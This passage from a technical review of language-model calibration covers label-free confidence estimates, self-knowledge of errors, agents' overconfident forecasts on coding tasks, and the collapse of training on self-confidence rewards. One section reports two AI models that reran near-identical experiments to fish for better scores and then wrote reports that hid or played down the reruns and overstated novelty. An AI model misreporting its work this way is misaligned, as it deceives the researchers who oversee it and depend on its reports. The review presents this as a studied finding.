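| Agreement with 100 replies | 0.090 | 0.836 | 0.074 |
| Predictor trained and recalibrated with correct answers | 0.051 | 0.732 | not reported |

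BASC removed more than half of the calibration error without any labels. On mathematics, it came close to the method that used correct answers. It was further behind on factual questions, where the version with a trained predictor had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12. The simpler version was less reliable when the questions changed. When it was transferred between the two sets of mathematics problems, its ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the uncorrected token probabilities.

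A proof shows that BASC's confidence approaches the true rate of agreement as the number of unlabelled questions, n, grows, provided that later questions come from the same source. The error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/6), so halving it takes about 64 times as many questions. With the few hundred questions in these experiments, the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

Even a perfect estimate of agreement can be a poor estimate of accuracy. Let C be the reported confidence, S the chance that another reply would agree with the answer, and Z equal 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Then

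|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|.

The left side is the calibration error at confidence C. The first term on the right is the error in estimating agreement, which unlabelled questions can reduce. The second term is the gap between accuracy and agreement, and measuring it requires knowing the correct answers.

### When a model repeats its mistakes

If a model has probability p of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, two of its replies match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 82% whether p is 90% or 10%. Agreement shows how strongly the model favours an answer, but that answer may be wrong.

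Two models can be equally accurate across many questions but differ widely in how often their own replies agree. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on each yes-or-no question, two of its replies to the same question match 82% of the time, so agreement understates its accuracy by 8 points. Another model might always give the right answer to nine questions out of ten and the wrong answer to the tenth. Its replies always match, so agreement overstates its accuracy by 10 points, and sampling more replies would not reveal the error.

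Agreement is therefore most useful when a model's errors are scattered. A slip in a long calculation could lead to many different wrong numbers, and two replies seldom arrive at the same one. This may be why agreement worked better on mathematics than on factual questions in the BASC experiments. A false belief learned from the training text is more likely to produce the same wrong answer each time. (Developers who use agreement as a training reward face the same problem.)

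In the trivia experiment, all three extra replies repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Agreement can at best tie these errors with correct answers, and AUROC counts a tie as half. Its AUROC for DeepSeek Flash therefore could not have exceeded (5 + 4 × ½)/9 = 0.78, even if it had ranked everything else perfectly. The measured value was 0.765, so almost all of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 came from these repeated mistakes. More replies might have broken some of the ties, but not for errors the model makes every time.

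### Does a model know more about its own errors than an outsider does?

People often know whether they were guessing when an observer can't tell. If language models have similar private information about their answers, it makes sense to get confidence estimates from the model that wrote them. Otherwise, a different model could predict at least as well whether the answers are correct.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have private information about their own correctness. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU questions. When the models could see the answers they were judging, Qwen2.5-7B was better at judging both its own and Llama3.1-8B's. It also knew more of the correct answers, which would help it to recognise mistakes. When the models saw only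 the questions, this advantage disappeared. Llama3.1-8B then predicted its own successes with 69.35% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B predicted Llama3.1-8B's successes with 69.0% accuracy. If Llama3.1-8B had private information about its own correctness, its lead should have been clearer.

The BASC experiments had a similar result. A predictor that used the answering model's own internal activity had an average AUROC of 0.708 for correctness, compared with 0.705 for one that used another model's representation of the same question and answer. Either the answering model's final internal state contained little extra information about its errors, or the simple predictor couldn't extract that information.

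Another model can even judge a model's attempts better than the model itself can. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had the small model Qwen3.5-9B attempt each of 100 computer tasks 32 times, then had several models pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded for each task. A random pick succeeded 42% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's own picks succeeded 54% of the time, and those of GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, succeeded 65% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded on 85% of the tasks, so each model picked a failed attempt on many tasks where a successful one was available.

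Kadavath and colleagues, however, found some evidence of self-knowledge. They compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text, and each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. But they point out that a predictor may simply learn which questions are hard for any model, which requires no self-knowledge.

In the BASC experiments, agreement among 100 replies had a higher AUROC (0.836) than a predictor trained on correct answers (0.732). So a model's behaviour contains information about its errors that isn't easy to get from a single reply. But anyone who can run the model 100 times can collect this information, so it isn't private.

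A record of past successes and failures may be a better guide to whether an answer is correct than a model's own confidence. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models and used it to predict whether new answers were correct. For Llama3.1-8B's answers to MMLU questions, this predictor had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.219 and 0.807 for P(True). Its AUROC on MMLU was also 0.265 higher than that of the much larger Llama3-70B's own confidence. On average, the shared predictor also did better than predictors trained on one model's record, although it had eight times as many graded answers to learn from.

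The shared predictor carried over well to other models but less well to other sets of questions. It needed recalibration on labelled answers from about 5% of the new set to match the calibration of a predictor trained on the new questions. Kadavath and colleagues had the same difficulty with P(IK) in 2022.

### Forecasting success on long tasks

A short answer either matches the reference or doesn't, but an agent that repairs software may take dozens of steps, any of which can go wrong. The user would like to know the agent's chance of success before paying for the work or accepting the result.

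In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that usually involve changing several files. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. It could read the code but couldn't see the results of the tests used to judge whether the solution worked.

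| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after the work, when asked to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were heavily overconfident, and their forecasts hardly distinguished successes from failures. The forecasts made before the work seem slightly more informative than those made after it, even though the models could use the finished repair when making the later ones. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts from the difficulty of the task. However, with only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant.

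Forecasts made during a task usually fell as the work went on. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, by which point it was below the true success rate. Its forecasts fell more on tasks that eventually succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). Over the same period, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts moved closer to the average success rate, improving its ECE from 0.32 to 0.19, but they became no better at identifying failures, and its AUROC stayed at 0.53.

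Asking the second agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. In one case, the agent gave a one-line repair an 85% chance of success in an ordinary review. When asked to look for bugs, it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and put the chance at 25%, and the repair failed. Across all tasks, this request reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about twice the cost.

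A lower ECE could mean that the reviewer found real faults or just that it became more pessimistic about everything. GPT-5.2-Codex just became more pessimistic, since its forecasts fell by about as much on successful tasks (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points). Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, which suggests that it found some real faults, although this difference could be chance.

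Kaddour and colleagues also used the actual outcomes to recalibrate GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary forecasts by Platt scaling. This reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, far lower than the search for bugs brought it. Discrimination stayed as poor as before, because the correction didn't reorder the forecasts. When forecasts contain so little information, the correction mostly moves them close to the average success rate, here 35%. With only 100 tasks, that average is uncertain by about 5 percentage points, so the calibration error on new tasks would probably be greater than 0.01.

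Consulting several models didn't make the predictions reliable. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these unanimous predictions were right.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident. On 1,140 short programming tasks, most models predicted their successes better than chance. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, although Claude models improved with each generation.

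Barkan and colleagues also tested ten models on the longer repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, asking for a new forecast after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. This seems to conflict with the falling forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues observed in Claude Opus 4.5. However, besides using a different model, Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate reviewer, whose instructions mentioned looking for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work.

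In October 2026, Suvarna and colleagues reported language models' forecasts of their own success on two sets of command-line tasks. Each model was given only the task description. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

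The difference between the models is clearest on individual tasks. For one task, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. For another task, Qwen3.5-9B gave an appropriately low forecast of 18% and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts, but when it reviewed those attempts, it judged 31 of them successful.

A user who knew only a model's average success rate could have made better forecasts than the model did. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of its attempts at the easier tasks, so a constant forecast of 72.8% would have had a Brier score of at most 0.20 (lower is better). GLM-5.2's own forecasts scored 0.21. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, while constantly forecasting each model's average success rate would have scored at most 0.25. But the user can learn that average only by checking outcomes.

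### Learning from outcomes

An agent might correct its overconfidence if it could see the results of its earlier attempts. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine paid programming tasks. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and the models could decline any task. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, so accepting every task would earn nothing on average. After each attempt, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

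Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after many failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the tasks, and its profits rose. Its discrimination hardly changed, so it seems to have become more cautious without getting better at predicting which tasks it would succeed at. GPT-4.1 changed its forecasts and decisions little and continued to earn almost nothing. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the losses came mainly from forecasts that were too high.

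Training on outcomes has a larger effect. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step of a task, its chance of eventual success (*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, October 2026). The agent attempted each task six times, and a Brier penalty compared its confidence at each step with the final outcome of that attempt. On simulated household tasks, this reduced the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the agent's success rate.

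It is harder to establish what the agent learned. Long attempts fail more often, so an agent that merely lowered its confidence over time would appear to foresee failure. In a related experiment with recorded attempts, the trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 on household tasks, while a formula that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79.

Hathidara therefore also measured confidence at the first step, where the number of steps can't help, and compared different attempts at the same task. The trained agent's confidence at the first step indicated which tasks it was likely to fail. Its confidence was much worse at distinguishing successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task. Such confidence could help a user choose which tasks to give the agent, but would be less useful for deciding whether to accept a particular piece of work.

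### Reports that overstate the results

Agents also assess their own work in the reports they write about it, which may not state a confidence level to compare with the outcome. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training technique for language models that improved on an existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent technique invented by people, which neither model had seen.

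Both models reported inflated results. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement of the human technique after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5's technique didn't help. When progress stalled, both reran nearly identical experiments, which makes a high score by luck more likely. If a useless technique's scores vary by about 1 point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Claude Fable 5's report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports also overstated how original the techniques were.

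These errors differ from the overconfident forecasts because the models had the relevant information. Their transcripts show both recognised the reruns would falsely raise their scores, and Claude Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In any case, better self-knowledge alone would not have corrected the reports, and the researchers had to check each result themselves.

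## Training a model on its own confidence

Some developers train a model using its assessment of its own answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a reference answer for every problem, and reference answers become harder to obtain as models approach or surpass human experts. If the model's confidence could replace them, developers could train on any collection of unlabelled questions. In practice, training on confidence often improves accuracy for a while, but prolonged training usually makes the model more confident and less accurate.

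### Rewards for certainty and agreement

A certainty reward is higher when the model gives its own reply a higher probability. One version is the average log probability of the T tokens in a reply y:

r(y) = (1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | the question and the earlier tokens)

It reaches its maximum, zero, when the model is certain of every token. Other versions reward low entropy, where the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens.

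An agreement reward needs several replies to the same question:

r(y) = 1 if y gives the most common answer among the replies, and 0 otherwise.

Neither reward formula includes the correct answer. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, a certainty reward is useful only if confidence is statistically related to correctness, and the model's outputs alone can't show whether it is. Neither reward is a proper scoring rule, because both are highest when the model puts all its probability on one answer, however likely that answer is to be wrong.

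### Sharpening

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) analyses how repeated training of this kind changes a model's answers to a single question. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current model, a penalty that discourages large changes. With an agreement reward, maximising this objective multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β).

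If the majority answer starts with a probability of 50%, or odds of 1, and β is 1, three successive rounds raise its odds to 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and its probability to 73%, 88% and 95%. The increase is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

He and colleagues state a theorem that the majority answer's share tends to 100% if that answer never changes and every update raises its share. These two conditions aren't quite enough, because a share that rises in ever smaller steps could level off at, say, 80%. The conclusion holds for full updates like those in the example, but each update in real training moves only part of the way.

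Sharpening can still improve accuracy. Suppose the majority answer makes up 50% of the model's replies to every question and is right on 70% of questions. On the other 30%, the correct answer makes up 20% of replies. A single reply is then right 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 41% of the time. After complete sharpening, the model always gives the majority answer, so it is right 70% of the time, but a majority vote before training would have been just as accurate. Sharpening also raises the majority answer's share of replies from 50% to 100%. With that share as its confidence, the model goes from 20 points underconfident to 30 points overconfident.

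### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained the base model Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with an agreement reward. At first, its accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose at least as much as it did when they trained with correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tried five rewards and varied four training settings, and performance eventually deteriorated under nearly every combination. With the most stable settings they found, training lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems, before performance deteriorated.

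The rewards failed in different ways:

- With majority voting, and with a certainty reward that compares the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, accuracy declined gradually.
- Rewarding the total probability of a reply made replies very short, because every extra token lowers the product.
- Rewarding low average entropy made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

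To see whether training corrected mistakes, the researchers also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a certainty reward. For 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial tendency to answer correctly or incorrectly. The model's answers changed from wrong to right on two of the others and from right to wrong on one.

An earlier study found a similar rise and fall on a shorter timescale. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested three certainty rewards and found that base models generally improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below their starting accuracy. One model specialised in mathematics kept improving. The early gains seem to have come mostly from formatting. On 500 mathematics problems, these were the results for Qwen2.5-3B:

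| Training steps | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

A test that accepts only correctly formatted answers would show a gain of 28 problems after 20 steps, although the model solved two fewer. (The paper gives 235 as the final total of right answers, but its own breakdown adds up to 261, so the totals for right and wrong answers appear to be swapped.)

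The same pattern appears in programming. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four certainty rewards and found that they helped at first but later risked reinforcing incorrect solutions. Training on correct answers also makes models overconfident, as Ma and colleagues found, but its reward favours the right answer.

### The role of the starting model

*No Free Lunch* attributes the early gains to high initial entropy. In its tests on blends of a base model's weights with those of its instruction-tuned version, the blends with higher entropy improved and those with lower entropy hardly did. He et al. object that entropy is a poor guide, because the base models they tested had higher entropy than related models that had been trained further, but collapsed sooner. The two findings are compatible, because a model that spreads its probability widely has more to gain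 from sharpening at first but may also be more likely to settle on wrong answers later.

He and colleagues argue that the outcome of this training depends on whether the starting model's confidence already tracks correctness. They propose using the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on correct answers. Across seven models, later collapse went with larger gains. He and colleagues say this measure needs no correct answers. The training itself uses none, but they define collapse as the step at which the self-generated reward matches the true reward less than 1% of the time, and detecting that requires correct answers.

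### Why small sets of problems avoid collapse

Training was more stable on fewer problems. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. The model remained stable with 128 or fewer problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour on those problems without changing its general behaviour much. As evidence, they report that training on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its starting point as training on 32, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

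Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more detailed explanation. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, and the model's preference on problem i, as a logit, is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

uᵢ affects only problem i, v affects all the problems, and λ is the strength of the shared effect, which could be a general bias towards one of the answers. With N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training, while every problem updates v. A small shared bias grows while most problems are undecided and shrinks once they are settled. Larger sets of problems take longer to settle, so the bias has more time to grow and can eventually lead the model to give the same answer to every problem.

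Ding's formula for the critical number of problems is

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial random bias and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling the shared effect therefore cuts the safe number of problems to roughly a quarter. Simulations of this simplified model agreed well with the formula.

Ding then trained small networks to compare the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. Networks built so that no shared bias could arise never collapsed, and adding a shared bias back restored the collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but measurements taken before reward training were poor predictors of which runs would collapse. The best predictions put the probability of collapse on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases, which is no better than always predicting collapse. In one setting where the theory implied almost no risk,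 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

Ding also tried to remedy this with a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common overall. The answers stayed balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned another pattern unrelated to the task. A developer who checked only for repeated answers would have missed this failure.

### When wrong votes cancel out

The theory of sharpening treats each question separately, so it can't explain why training on some problems corrects mistakes on others. He et al. observed this effect even when the model's majority answer was wrong on nearly all problems in a training set of 32. The model became certain of those answers, yet its accuracy on other problems improved.

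Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at a whole batch of problems. In their measurements, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether they push the model in a common direction. Together, 100 unrelated errors push the model only about 10 times as far as one error does, whereas 100 errors in the same direction push it 100 times as far.

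A test on Qwen3-1.7B changed 20% of the correct labels. Choosing these labels at random left the expected update pointing in the same direction as with correct labels (a cosine of about 1), but choosing them by reply length lowered the cosine to 0.29. Majority votes had an effect similar to random errors, with a cosine of 0.997.

Training on the votes also fixed some mistakes. The larger Qwen3-4B's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 difficult problems that weren't used in training. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would fix. On a broader set of 500 problems, training on the votes raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, whereas training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%.

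These results show that self-generated labels can teach a model more than its existing majority answers. But Wilson and colleagues needed correct answers to find out that the errors were unrelated. They expect vote-based training to fail where many errors have a common cause, such as a widespread misconception. Their runs were also too short to show long-term effects.

### Teaching a model to report its agreement

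Developers can reward a model for stating a confidence that matches how often it gives the same answer, instead of rewarding high confidence. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 32 replies to each unlabelled question. If 20 of them give the same answer, the target confidence for that answer is 20/32, or about 63%. *TTCL* then applies a Brier penalty to the stated confidence, as RLCR does, but measures it against this target instead of the correct answer.

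The method also rewards the most common answer, so the model may give that answer more often, which would raise the target confidence even if the answer is wrong. To limit this feedback, the method takes its targets from a stored record of earlier replies. The record starts with the model's replies before training, and each pass through the questions adds new replies with a weight of only 1%. After ten passes, the original replies still account for about 90% of the target.

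This greatly reduced overconfidence. On a set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.873 to 0.190, and its accuracy rose from 9.6% to 14.8%. When the target was instead 100% for the majority answer and 0% for all others, the ECE fell only to 0.751. Much of the improvement therefore came from preserving the disagreement among replies.

An error of 19 points is still large, and on another set of factual questions the same model's ECE was 0.330 after training. The method's guarantee depends on how closely agreement matches accuracy, which, as with BASC, nobody can check without labels.

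### Confidence drift without a reward

A model can become overconfident by learning from its own answers even when nothing explicitly rewards confidence. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions, trained it on those answers, and repeated this for five rounds. After each round, they tested the model on the same 600 multiple-choice questions.

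The starting model was so overconfident, with an average confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 57.3%, that further changes would have been hard to see. The researchers therefore used labelled questions to fit a temperature of about 10.5, which roughly calibrated the starting model, and applied the same temperature after the five rounds of training.

| | Starting model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
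| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Accuracy on the fifth of answers with the highest confidence | 86.7% | 80.0% |

Accuracy and overall discrimination hardly changed, but the model became overconfident by 4.9 percentage points and its most confident answers became less reliable.

### Why the drift isn't inevitable

In theory, training a model once on exact samples of its own answers shouldn't change it on average. Training on an answer y pushes the weights in the direction ∇ log p(y), the gradient of its log probability. Averaged over answers drawn from the model itself, this push is

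Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Training on A raises the logit of A by an amount proportional to 0.3, and training on B lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.7. The average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

Sumit and colleagues' procedure departed from this ideal in two common ways. One was truncated sampling, which leaves out unlikely tokens. They sampled only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 95%. If one token has a probability of 96%, the model always chooses it, and training raises its probability further because no other token is ever sampled to offset the increase. The model had only one token to choose from for 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds.

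The other departure was training on each answer twice. By the second pass, the model has already changed, so the stored answer is no longer a fresh sample from it. In an extreme case, a model that gives A a 70% probability and B 30% trains on a single sampled answer until it is certain. It will become certain of A in 70% of runs and of B in 30%. The average probability of A across runs is still 70%, but the model's confidence is now close to 100% in every run.

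Changing the procedure confirmed that both departures mattered. The entropy of the model's own answers fell by about 60% over four rounds of the original procedure. These were the average shares of entropy that remained from one round to the next:

| Procedure | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| Two passes on half the answers, truncated sampling | 88.1% |
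| One pass, truncated sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% |

Training twice on half the answers takes as many steps as training once on all of them, so the benefit of a single pass doesn't come only from training less. The last row comes from a single run, in which the model ended up underconfident by 7.3 points on the multiple-choice questions. Stable entropy on one task therefore didn't guarantee stable calibration on another.

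In a single run, selecting answers by confidence worsened the model's calibration. Training only on the more confident half of the answers left the model overconfident by 4.6 points, while training on a random half barely changed its calibration.

### Repairing the drift by matching entropy

Because most of the drift was a general rise in confidence, Sumit and colleagues could correct it with one number per round. Their repair has three steps:

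1. Calibrate the starting model with a temperature fitted on labelled questions.
2. Measure the average entropy of its calibrated predictions on a set of unlabelled questions.
3. After each round of training, choose the temperature that gives the new model the same average entropy on those questions.

They compared this with keeping the original temperature and with fitting a new one on labels. The table gives the ECE for each:

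| Model and training | Original temperature | Matched entropy | New labelled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, own answers | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 1.7B, loss that gives less weight to confident tokens | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| 1.7B, half own answers and half reference answers | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| 8B, reference answers only | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

Matching entropy worked about as well as refitting the temperature on labelled data. For the original procedure, neither improved on the old temperature, because the drift was still small. Matching entropy helped most after forms of training that had made the model strongly underconfident.

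The labels used in the first step are essential because the repair can only preserve calibration the starting model already has. Without them, that model's average confidence would have been about 39 points too high, and matching its entropy would have preserved the error.

Matching entropy also relies on accuracy staying roughly the same. If training had lowered the model's accuracy from 57% to 40%, matching entropy would still have returned its average confidence to about 57%, leaving it overconfident by 17 points. If training had taught the model many new facts, matching entropy would have made it underconfident. Accuracy stayed between 55% and 58% in all the 1.7B experiments, so they don't test either case.

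### Borrowing calibration from another model

Matching entropy uses an earlier version of the same model as the reference. A developer can also use the base model to correct a version that later training has made overconfident. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) starts from the simplest approach, choosing the temperature that brings the post-trained model's predictions closest to the base model's on unlabelled questions. This makes the post-trained model underconfident, mainly because the two models sometimes prefer different answers. If post-training has taught a model the right answer to a question, the base model may assign that answer a probability of only 20%, and matching the base model penalises a justified increase in confidence. *DiCal* (2026) also fits a single temperature from the base model's predictions, but takes account of where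 the two models' internal processing diverges.

Kong and colleagues instead change the stronger model's predictions only as far as needed to remove contradictions with the reference. In their example of the two investment forecasters, such a contradiction would let a third party bet with both and be guaranteed a profit. The correction also keeps most of what the stronger model has learned. In their tests, it never lowered accuracy, and it raised Ministral-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, from 79.2% to 80.5%.

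Its effect on calibration varied. These are the ECEs on two sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Model and questions | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | After label-free correction | After labelled temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.033 | 0.125 | 0.066 | 0.058 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.018 | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.034 | 0.200 | 0.029 | 0.094 |
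| Ministral-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.139 | 0.168 | 0.030 | 0.074 |

For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Redux, the reference was very well calibrated, but the correction removed less than a third of the error. In the last row, the corrected model was much better calibrated than its reference. The guarantee covers only the score, so neither result follows from it.

The method needs a well-calibrated reference model and enough unlabelled questions to estimate how often the two models produce each pair of predictions, which can be difficult for rare pairs. Base models are a reasonable reference for short multiple-choice questions, but a riskier one for mathematics with written-out reasoning, where Nakkiran and colleagues found them poorly calibrated.

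## Estimating accuracy on new kinds of input without labels

Developers often have labelled data from the setting where they trained a model, but only unlabelled inputs from the setting where people will use it. Estimating accuracy on these inputs requires an assumption about the missing labels, and methods differ in which assumption they make.

### Why the estimate depends on an assumption

Suppose a classifier diagnoses an illness from a single blood test. At the original hospital, half of the patients are ill. The result is normal for 90% of healthy patients and 40% of ill ones, so 65% of all results are normal. The classifier predicts "healthy" after a normal result and "ill" after an abnormal one, so it is right for 90% of healthy patients and 60% of ill ones, or 75% overall.

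At a new clinic, only 50% of the results are normal. There are two simple explanations:

- *The clinic selects patients by their test results.* A given result then means the same as it did at the hospital, where 69% of patients with a normal result were healthy and 86% of those with an abnormal one were ill. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is 77.5%. Researchers call this covariate shift.
- *The illness is more common at the clinic.* Healthy and ill patients then get the same results as before, but in different proportions. Half of the results can be normal only if 80% of the patients are ill, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. Accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 66%. Researchers call this label shift.

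| | Normal results | Patients who are ill | Healthy after a normal result | Ill after an abnormal result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 65% | 50% | 69% | 86% | 75% |
| Clinic that selects by result | 50% | 58% | 69% | 86% | 77.5% |
| Clinic where the illness is more common | 50% | 80% | 36% | 96% | 66% |

As in the two-worlds argument, the clinic's unlabelled results are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them can show whether accuracy has risen or fallen. Someone who knows how the clinic admits patients might be able to tell.

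Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in a new setting can be determined only if the assumptions fix how likely each label is, given each input, in that setting. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the original setting and of the new inputs. For example, suppose two classifiers differ only in their diagnosis after a normal result. Knowing both accuracies would be enough to calculate how often patients with normal results are healthy. Anyone who could estimate the accuracy of every classifier could therefore also work out the best diagnosis for every input, so no single method can work for all kinds of shift.

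A weaker assumption may not be enough to determine accuracy. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies an assumption that covers both covariate shift and label shift. Under this assumption, the frequency of each combination of input and label can change by one factor that depends on the input and another that depends on the label. Both explanations of the clinic's results satisfy it, as do many others, so this classifier's accuracy could be anywhere from just above 50% to 78.6%.

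If covariate shift is a safe assumption, the usual method is importance weighting, which weights each labelled example by how common its input is in the new setting relative to the old one. Here each normal result from the hospital counts 0.5/0.65 = 0.77 times and each abnormal one 0.5/0.35 = 1.43 times. The method can't assign a weight to a kind of input that never occurred at the hospital. The labelled patients must also be representative of the hospital's patients, and they may not be if doctors confirmed the diagnosis only for some. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) corrects for both covariate shift and this selective labelling, assuming that doctors chose whom to test based on recorded information. On intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that correct for only one.

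### Thresholded confidence

For images and text, the inputs are too varied to count in this way, so most methods rely on the model's confidence. The simplest estimate is the average confidence on the new inputs, which is right only if the model's average confidence matches its accuracy there. Garg and colleagues propose a different method, average thresholded confidence:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out examples from the original setting. Suppose it is 80%.
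2. Find the threshold that 80% of those examples exceed in confidence. Suppose it is 0.62.
3. Count the new inputs with confidence above 0.62. If 65% of them exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

The method sets the threshold so that, in the original setting, as many wrong answers fall above it as right answers fall below it. It assumes that these two numbers are also equal in the new setting.

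The table shows how far two estimates were from the true accuracy on average, in percentage points. Both used confidence recalibrated on the original data. The thresholded version used entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, instead of the top probability.

| Original and new images | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 6.0 | 0.8 |
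| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images, other times and places | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, same subgroups | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, same subgroups | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 |

New subgroups are types of a known class that were missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar breeds in a class of dogs. Thresholding still performed better than the alternatives on these subgroups, but an average error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most deployment decisions.

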